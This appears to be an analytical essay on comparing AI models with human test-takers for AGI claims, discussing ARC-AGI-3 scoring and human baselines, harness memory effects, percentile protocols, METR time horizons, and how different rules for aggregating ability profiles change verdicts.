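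Zhou and colleagues try to predict the failures by rating every question on 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere and so takes contamination into account. A separate rating of how hard the answer is to guess takes guessing into account.

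GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written instructions for each scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and worked out an ability profile for each. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Unlike a score from factor analysis, this figure doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison.

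An ability profile can explain a failure as well as predict it. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this, and an average of the four abilities would hide the shortfall.

To make more exact predictions, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, trained a separate statistical program for each language model. The program learned from the ratings of past questions and the model's right and wrong answers, then estimated the model's chance of success on other questions. The first column of figures below shows how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would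 give 0.5, and perfect predictions would give 1.

| Questions to predict | Chance of ranking a pair correctly | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Other questions from the same tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The researchers trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of each question. It did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on new ones (0.79). The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something about the questions that carries over to unfamiliar tasks, which premise 2 requires of a test.

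On new benchmarks, however, the program ranked one pair in four wrongly. Its accuracy also dropped more for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 than for the others. Developers have since released far better models than o1, the strongest in the study, and the battery has too few difficult questions for them. The new benchmarks were also sets of written questions. They included little that tested understanding of other people's beliefs and intentions, and few tasks that involved interacting with anyone. So even if the program can predict how a model will do on another exam, it may not predict how the model will do on a job that lasts three weeks.

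Nor is an ability level a percentile. A score of 4.3 in the natural sciences doesn't reveal how many people would do better. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attempts to connect the two by estimating p, the share of the world's population that would answer each question correctly, and converting it into a level of difficulty:

level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. This scale would compare models with people in general, including those in countries that took no part in the OECD's survey. But the observed scores come from particular groups of test-takers, and a language model adjusts them to estimate how everyone else would score, because nobody has collected answers from most of the world's population.

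## How people and models are measured on the same tasks

A model's percentile depends on the conditions under which people take the test, as well as on the reference population. Someone who is well paid and allowed three attempts will usually score higher than the same person would if unpaid and allowed only one. Evaluators have to make similar choices for the model, and each choice can raise or lower the model's percentile without any change in its abilities.

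ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, is a useful case because its makers have published detailed records of their human testers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares, has a few keys to press, and must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. People see the grid as a picture, while a model receives it as text, so this isn't a text task for people. But the games test whether someone can learn something unfamiliar, which the revised version of premise 3 requires of an AGI.

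### What 100 per cent means

The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of moves the model made (a) with the number a typical successful tester made (h):

level score = (h / a)²

An unfinished level scores zero, and using fewer moves than people earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

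Squaring makes the score hard to interpret. A model that finishes all five levels but uses twice as many moves as people scores 25 per cent. A model that matches people on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40 per cent, even though it finished fewer levels.

The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, by which it means that at least two of the about ten people who tested each game finished every level. But its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and only 145 of them, or 42 per cent, ended with the game solved. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

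The 100 per cent is also a rule of selection and not a discovery about people. The foundation sent a game back to its developer if fewer than two testers solved it, so every game in the final set was bound to be solvable. The rule isn't very strict either. If only one person in five could solve a certain game, the chance that at least two out of ten testers would do so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62

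or 62 per cent. A game that defeats four people in five can easily count as solvable by humans.

"Human level" was ambiguous in the same way on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version. At least two people solved each task, but the average tester scored about 60 per cent. A model that scored 70 per cent would be above the average tester but well below the 100 per cent that testers reached collectively.

The scoring formula also picks its typical tester only from the people who completed a level. The foundation ranks them by their number of moves and takes the one in the middle. Twelve people played the public game sp80 and two finished it, so the standard for its last level comes from those two. This is like ranking GPT-4 only against people who passed the bar exam, and it makes a model look worse than a comparison with the median of all testers would.

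The foundation first used an even higher standard, comparing models with the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March. It later changed this because one player's lucky early choice could set the standard for everyone else.

### Recruiting, paying and timing people

The foundation tested 486 people from many professions at a centre in San Francisco, on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. It didn't select them for special skills. But people who can spend 90 minutes at a test centre on a weekday aren't a random sample of adults, and it's hard to say whether they're better or worse than average at puzzle games.

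Testing fewer people doesn't favour either the people or the model, but it makes the model's percentile less precise. A model exactly at the median of all adults could easily beat as few as two or as many as eight people in a sample of ten. It would usually beat between 40 and 60 in a sample of 100, and between about 470 and 530 in a sample of 1,000. ARC-AGI-3 averages over many levels, so some of these errors cancel out, but a claim about any one game is based on about ten people.

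Each tester received $115 to $140 for the session and another $5 for every game solved. The $5 bonus was a weak reason to persist with a difficult game, especially when the next one might be easier. The median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, although players had 20 minutes before staff asked them to wrap up, so most people who failed must have given up. Larger bonuses would probably have raised the human scores, so the low pay favours the model in the comparison.

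Some of the foundation's other rules favour people. It excluded sessions in which testers rushed through the games with little effort, and it didn't count attempts of 30 moves or fewer. Both rules make sense for measuring what people can do when they try, but evaluators rarely discard a model's run because the model gave up too early. Whether to keep unmotivated people in the sample depends on the claim being tested, since some people are unmotivated at work too.

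Time limits usually favour the model, which reads and writes much faster than a person. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves instead of minutes, but this helps the model in another way. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score does not count anything the model computes between moves. People's thinking between moves is not counted either, but they had to stop after 30 minutes at most.

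That computation can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best run cost $18,817 on the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, or about $340 a game. A tester who was paid $130 for a session of nine games cost less than $20 a game, even with the bonus. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity a tester's brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Per game, the model therefore cost about 20 times as much as a tester's pay and hundreds of thousands of times as much as the electricity for a tester's brain.

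An alternative is to give both sides the same amount of time. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI research assistants, mentions RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at stated time budgets. The result then depends heavily on the length of the budget. If people's success declines more slowly than models' as tasks get longer, as Ord's revised figures suggest, models will look better against people under a two-hour limit than under a two-week one.

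### The same instructions in different forms

People and models got the same short instructions in ARC-AGI-3, and the staff didn't tell the human testers that they were helping to evaluate AI. Neither group had much reason to limit the number of moves, because testers earned their bonus for solving a game regardless of how many moves they used, and OpenAI notes that models aren't told how the test is scored.

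But the format favours people, who see coloured shapes at a glance, while the model gets 4,096 cells as text and has to work out where the shapes are. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes models' performance on the benchmark to perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees, pointing to a version of one game, TR87, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero alone and 97.1 per cent with software that researchers at Duke University had built around it, although the pictures still arrived as text. That isn't decisive, because the software let the model write programs to extract information from earlier pictures, which could have made up for poor perception.

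The same problem affects tools, because it is easier to give people and models the same tools than to make sure both benefit equally. Giving both a calculator is fair enough, but giving both the programming language Python mostly helps the model, since few adults can program. A badly designed website would favour people, who have had years of practice with such sites.

### One attempt or several

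ARC-AGI-3's testers had one attempt at each game, although they could restart the level they were on. More attempts help whichever side gets them, and evaluators can repeat a model's run far more cheaply than they can bring back a person. If a model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

or 92 per cent. That figure would be relevant to someone who can recognise the right answer, such as a programmer with an automatic check. It would be misleading for a tenant who asks for legal advice once and acts on it.

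Choosing the best of several settings has a similar effect. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at several levels of "reasoning effort", which control how much the model writes to itself before it answers. In ARC Prize's own test software, the model scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort, 54.8 at high and 62.7 at the maximum. ARC Prize published all of these scores, so readers can see how much the choice matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the result improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation for scores that change around a launch, saying that developers are still adjusting the model and its settings.

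A stricter rule counts only tasks that the model gets right every time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the exam checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly on every attempt. The hackathon's prize money goes to people who find more tasks that the best models get wrong.

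This rule is stricter than it sounds, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, has only about a 60 per cent chance of being right ten times in a row. People make mistakes too, so showing that models are less reliable than the median adult would require testing people repeatedly on the same questions. That is difficult because people remember their previous answers, whereas a model in a new conversation has no access to them.

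### Remembering between moves

A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory during a test. In the foundation's standard harness, the best score on the 55 games rose from 0.50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. In between, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported. If every game had five levels, a model could have scored 0.50 per cent by finishing only the first level of four games at human speed.

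ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same games on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The gap came mostly from how much the model could remember. The standard harness, which produced the lower score, carries forward only the notes the model writes, so the reasoning behind each move is lost before the next. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long session.

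OpenAI had found the problem in July while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. Besides discarding the model's reasoning, the standard harness deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42. Typical players need about 50 moves for one of the levels in the public game vc33. A model that took as many moves would therefore have lost the start of the level from its record before reaching the end.

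| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra at high effort, September 2026 | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The public games are easier for both people and machines, so the first row isn't comparable with the others. (The semi-private games are kept secret, though there is a small risk that they leak when the foundation sends them to a company's servers.) The figures therefore can't support the claim reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, because Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games and Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the semi-private ones.

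Memory affected scores more than reasoning effort did. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The adapter also used 49 per cent fewer tokens than the foundation's other harness on the runs that succeeded in both, because a model that remembers the game doesn't have to work it out again at every move.

The fair score depends on what is being compared. The standard harness runs every model under the same conditions, so TNW is right to compare those two models by their scores on it, 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8. But the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The standard harness takes that memory away from the model, which then plays rather like the woman who can't form new memories and has only a notebook to help her. The Provider Adapter seems closer to equal conditions for comparing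 a model with people.

The foundation objects to harnesses because a clever engineer can put the answer into the software. The Duke harness supports this worry, since it worked on the version of TR87, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on another game, BP35, with or without it. The Decoder reports that Chollet now rejects software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. Retained reasoning and condensed history meet that condition. TNW also mentions that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia, but whether that harness would qualify depends on how much Nvidia's engineers knew about the games when they built it.

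With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human standard on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average, according to Research & Development World. The human standard leaves out everyone who got stuck, so Astra is far above the median tester at these games. It was probably above the average tester on the standard harness too, because OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for people was for the public games, and people presumably score lower on the harder ones.

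This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something unfamiliar as well as an ordinary person can, though it is uncertain how unfamiliar the games were. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Witness results don't cover Astra. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model is AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

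### Google DeepMind's protocol

ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of learning. Burnell and colleagues want to make the same sort of comparison for all ten faculties on their list, which also includes attention, reasoning and social cognition. Under their protocol, an evaluator gives the system and a large sample of people the same set of many tasks for each faculty, then calculates what percentage of those people the system beats in each one.

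Each task should isolate one faculty, so that a failure shows what the system is bad at. Some tasks should be easy for people, and others should test the limits of human ability. The formats should vary, because a system may be good at multiple choice and poor at open questions. The evaluator should keep the tasks secret, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results.

Keeping test tasks secret may not be enough to make them new to a model. The ARC Prize Foundation kept its ARC-AGI-2 test tasks private, but when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to colours by the benchmark's number code, which the foundation had not given it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material. A developer can generate millions of puzzles similar to the public ones, so a secret puzzle may still be familiar to the model. An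 evaluator would need tasks that are both secret and different in kind from anything published.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school or the equivalent. They chose this group to include a wide range of people while requiring the knowledge and skills that usually develop through formal education. It sets a higher bar than a sample of all adults would, but a much lower one than a sample of skilled adults. The people and the system should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools.

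Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the rule creates a difficulty when systems use tools. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Letting people search as well makes the comparison fair, but the test then compares how well they and the system search. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and because customers use the whole system. The same model can therefore have a different percentile in each product that contains it.

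People have to recognise letters by sight before they can understand a page, while a model receives text directly. For reading, Burnell and colleagues also suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it in the normal way. This standard lets the model keep its advantage without assuming that it and the person are doing the same thing.

A percentile from this protocol would have a margin of error because of random variation, poor prompts and imperfect tasks. Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting that margin for every faculty, so that a system measured at the 52nd percentile isn't declared better than the median person when its true percentile could as easily be the 45th.

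The profiles in their paper are hypothetical, and as of late November 2026 nobody seems to have published a complete one for a real system. There are still no good tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning) and social cognition. In March, Burnell and Kelly announced a contest on the data science site Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes, for tests of these five abilities.

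One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used it to test eight models on questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. GAUGE fills part of a gap, because it is not established how well the median adult judges their own certainty. But the announcement describes no human sample, so GAUGE can so far only rank models against each other. Comparing them with the median adult would require giving the test to a few hundred adults.

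### What evaluators leave out

Published comparisons often omit the conditions that decide them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, sets out what a developer should state about a human baseline:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
- what resources they could use and under what conditions they worked
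- how well they did, and why the developer chose that summary of their scores
- how their test differed from the model's

A developer who didn't test people should explain why and offer some other point of reference, such as experts' judgement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three. The sample was small and the reports are now old, so the comparison shows only that leading developers were leaving gaps at the time.

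The omissions can also put the model at a disadvantage. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic studies of AI capabilities and checks whether they tested an old model, a weaker model from the same family or a poorly configured one. Any of these lowers the model's score and makes people look better by comparison. The audit draws on work by Wei and colleagues (2025) on human baselines and treats a rigorous human comparison as necessary but not sufficient, since even a carefully recruited sample of 1,000 adults doesn't correct for testing an old, weaker model.

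Using a language model to grade the answers can introduce another bias. It may give higher marks to longer answers or to whichever answer comes first, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* notes. Models tend to write more than people, so a bias toward length would raise their scores relative to people's. Evaluators can check for this by having people grade some of the same answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

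### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable, rather than how many people the model beats. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time increases. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

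A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours measure the person's time, and the model may finish in ten minutes. The half is a share of tasks, so it doesn't mean that the model is at the 50th percentile of people.

Suppose a model completes ten out of 20 two-hour tasks. If every skilled person completes 18, the model does worse than all of them. If most complete only six, because the tasks are difficult and the deadline is short, the model does better than most of them. Its time horizon is two hours either way. Compared with adults in general, the model would be near the top in both cases, because most adults can't do two-hour programming tasks. So the time horizon doesn't directly support or refute the claim about the median person. It is more useful for measuring how far a model's ability extends as tasks get longer,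 which short tests can't show.

The time horizon has become less useful for measuring the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When the model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks and on the shape of the curve that the evaluator assumes.

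Longer tasks would solve this, but timing people on them takes a lot of labor. If five skilled people each did the same ten 40-hour tasks, the work would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

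## How a profile of scores becomes one verdict

An evaluator may test a model on ten abilities under fair conditions, with human scores for each, and still not know whether it matches the median person, because the model will usually be above the 50th percentile in some abilities and below it in others. The evaluator also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the capability profile into one score or verdict. Different rules can give opposite verdicts on the same profile.

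### One profile under five rules

Suppose a model's percentile scores are 99, 99, 95, 90, 90, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 5, and that it needs a result of 50 to match the median person.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (arithmetic mean) | (99 + 99 + … + 5) / 10 | 67.8 | Pass |
| Majority | Count the abilities at 50 or above | 7 of 10 | Pass |
| Geometric mean | (99 × 99 × … × 5)^(1/10) | 52.0 | Bare pass |
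| Harmonic mean | 10 / (1/99 + 1/99 + … + 1/5) | 28.0 | Fail |
| Floor | Take the lowest score | 5 | Fail |

The rules differ in whether and how strengths make up for weaknesses. With the average, ten more points in one ability make up for ten fewer in any other. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, which gives low scores more influence. If the model's lowest score fell from 5 to 3, the average would drop only to 67.6, but the geometric mean would drop to 49.4 and the verdict would change.

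The harmonic mean, the formula for average speed over equal distances, is harsher. A driver who covers ten miles at 90 miles an hour and the next ten at 10 averages only 18, because the slow stretch takes up most of the time. Similarly, the model's single score of 5 adds more to the formula's sum of reciprocals than the other nine scores combined. Under the floor rule, strengths never make up for a weakness. Under a majority count, a model can fail on up to four of the ten scores, however badly, and still meet the standard, but a 99 counts no more than a bare pass.

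Which assumption is reasonable depends on how many abilities a typical task needs. If each task uses only one of the ten, chosen at random, 70 per cent of tasks avoid the model's three weak abilities. If each task needs three different abilities, only 35 of the 120 possible combinations avoid them, or 29 per cent. With five abilities per task, the share falls to 8 per cent. The median person has weaknesses that affect some tasks too, so the model won't necessarily do worse than people on the tasks that need its weak abilities. But the average is a better guide to performance on trivia questions than on organising a roof repair, which takes reading, writing, reasoning, memory and planning.

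### From most tasks to the floor

The "most cognitive tasks" rule in "Levels of AGI" doesn't settle whether the invented model qualifies as Competent AGI. If "most" means more than half, and each ability covers the same number of tasks, it does. If the model has to reach the median in eight of the ten abilities, which is closer to the very high percentage the paper suggests, it fails because its eighth-best score is 40.

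Whether a model meets a quota of tasks also depends on who writes them. If 95 out of 100 tasks tested the model's seven strong abilities, the model could meet even a 90 per cent quota while remaining at the 5th percentile in another important ability.

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues wrote that the floor of a capability profile determines a system's level of AGI. They cite "Levels of AGI" for this rule, but it is stricter than "most", because it requires 100 per cent of the scores to reach a level. The invented model can't be Competent under this rule, however good its other scores are. They argue that a model whose floor remains at the Emerging level is less likely to have much effect on jobs or society, because most important work needs at least some memory and planning.

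They also expect that very uneven systems could transform some sectors long before their lowest scores are high. These two views are compatible if the lowest scores determine only whether to call a system AGI, and the highest scores determine which jobs it changes first. They hypothesize that an uneven system will tend to complement workers, who can fill in its gaps, while a more even one may have little effect until it becomes cheaper than a person and then replace people quickly.

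A technical drawback of the floor is that it depends on the length of the list. Morris and colleagues mention that psychologists' lists usually have about ten to twenty broad abilities, whereas an American database of occupations has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Adding a skill to the list can lower the floor but never raise it. Nobody is above the median in all 14,000, so anyone who wants a model to fail can make it fail by dividing its abilities finely enough.

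### Above the median in everything

Burnell and colleagues describe three types of profile that their protocol could produce. A system below the human median in one or more of their ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten will probably do well in many of them. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the human sample. Burnell and colleagues don't declare any of these the pass mark for AGI, but moving from the first type to the second is demanding, because a system can't make up for a below-median score in one faculty with high scores in the others.

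Few people would score above the median in all ten abilities. If the abilities were independent, the chance would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. People's abilities are correlated, so the chance is higher. We can assume that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. This correlation is realistic enough, because it puts 55 per cent of the variation on one general factor, within the range that psychologists usually find.

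Each of a person's scores, measured from the median, then behaves like the sum of two independent parts with equal spread. One part, S, is the same for all ten abilities, and the other, E, is different for each. The person is above the median in ability number i when

S + Eᵢ > 0, which is the same as Eᵢ > −S

The person is above the median in everything when −S is lower than all ten E's. Bell curves are symmetrical, so −S has the same distribution as each E. Each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that −S is the lowest is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

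By the same reasoning, −S is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the order. A person is therefore as likely to be above the median in none of the ten abilities as in five or all of them, so it is easy to see how strict each quota is.

| Abilities above the median | Share of people, correlation 0.5 | Share of people, independent abilities |
|---|---|---|
| At least six of ten | 45% | 38% |
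| At least eight of ten | 27% | 5% |
| All ten | 9% | 0.1% |

Ten people in eleven would fail the strictest of these, which is a problem for anyone who agrees with *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* that a definition should include the average person. Burnell and colleagues conclude that a system above all ten medians can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but this is true only for each faculty taken separately. On the assumptions above, a system exactly at every median would beat 9 per cent of people on all ten faculties and lose to another 9 per cent on all ten. The other 82 per cent would be better than the system on some faculties and worse on others.

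A fairer comparison would apply the same rule to each person as to the model, and only then work out the model's percentile. With correlations of 0.5, the typical adult's weakest ability out of ten is at about the 14th percentile, so that is the floor a model needs in order to match the median person's floor. This is how the invented model compares:

| Rule | Model's result | Share of adults with a lower result |
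|---|---|---|
| Average | 67.8 | About 78% |
| Number of abilities at or above the median | 7 | 64% |
| Floor | 5 | About 25% |

The rules still give different verdicts, but they differ less than before. A floor at the 5th percentile is less unusual than it sounds, because one adult in four has an ability that weak or weaker. A model that scored at or above the 20th percentile in every ability would have a higher floor than most people, although it might be below the median in several abilities.

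The all-ten rule also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose a system is slightly above the median in every faculty, and each test has a 90 per cent chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten tests show it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Evaluators who follow Burnell and colleagues' advice to report uncertainty would not declare such a system a failure because of one unlucky result.

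Requiring the 99th percentile in everything is stricter still. On the same assumptions, roughly one person in 100,000 would reach it, so a sample of 1,000 people would almost certainly include nobody who did. Burnell and colleagues consider a slightly stronger test, in which the system must match the best person in the sample at each faculty, but they note that it is hard to tell how much of a sample's maximum is due to chance.

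### Ten domains and one average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known single score. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a higher standard than the median person. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into how mental test scores correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. Each of ten domains is worth ten points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

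| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
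| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

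GPT-5 scored lowest in long-term memory storage, where it got zero. Its second-lowest score was in speed, even though it reads, writes and does arithmetic much faster than people, because seven of the ten points were for tasks such as reacting to an image or moving a pointer. In retrieval, it got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Khoja and Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts without web access.

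Many of the lost points have nothing to do with text. Khoja and Hiscott mention a visual reasoning test on which the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when they got the puzzles as written descriptions. A rough text-only version of the score would leave out sight, sound and pointer movements, and keep reading, writing and arithmetic from the speed tests. GPT-5 had 45 of the remaining 65 points, or 69 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-4. But the zero for long-term storage remains, so the text-only floor is still zero.

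GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is a share of points, not a percentile, and we can't tell whether it is above or below the median person's score. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't give the whole battery to a sample of people, and Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier AGI tests, including this one, lack good human comparisons. The median adult wouldn't get 100 per cent. The sample questions cover the molecular shape of sulphur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and few adults remember any calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents mastery of everything tested, not just having a college degree.

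It is hard to see why speed at tasks like moving a pointer should have the same weight as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, but changing them makes only a moderate difference. Leaving out speed would raise GPT-5's score to 60 per cent, and doubling the weight of long-term storage would lower it to 52 per cent. Using the lowest score in the profile instead of the average would lower it to zero.

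Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on their own total score. A system with 90 per cent overall and zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. Khoja and Hiscott similarly say a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Both comparisons support requiring a minimum score for each ability rather than adding up points.

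However, averaging and a floor give the same final verdict in their framework, because each domain is worth at most ten points and a system can reach 100 only with full marks in all of them. Strengths can make up for weaknesses only in scores below 100, such as the one people used to say that GPT-5 was "halfway to AGI". Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. The 95 per cent threshold allows some compensation, since a model with full marks in nine domains and slightly more than half marks for long-term storage would meet it.

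The same kind of cap would make the invented model with ten percentiles fail, because counting every score above 50 as 50 lowers its average from 67.8 to 41.5. With this cap, a model can average 50 only if it reaches the median in every ability.

### Whether a workaround counts

Because the zero for long-term storage has so much influence, it matters how GPT-5 got it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. For example, a model can keep a huge amount of text in working memory instead of learning anything permanently, or search the web instead of recalling a fact reliably. They don't want such workarounds to be mistaken for the abilities they replace.

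*a bad definition of agi*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the line between an ability and a workaround is arbitrary. The test disables external tools for long-term memory, so a score of zero there is unsurprising. But GPT-5 took the test in a mode that let it reason in writing before answering, which uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. If using saved notes counts as a workaround, reasoning in writing could count as one too. The post gives the example of an AI made of four parts that are stupid separately but together are as intelligent as a person, like the packs of wolf-like creatures in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Such a system could be an AGI and still fail a test that disabled some of its parts.

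An evaluator can answer the last point by testing the four parts together. The complaint about workarounds is harder to dismiss, but Hendrycks and colleagues give a practical reason for their rule, which is that long prompts are expensive, overload the model and don't work for jobs that take weeks. That is a claim about performance, so the evaluator could test it. The model could keep its notes and the person a notebook, and both could answer questions three weeks later. If the model did as well as the person, its method of remembering would matter much less.

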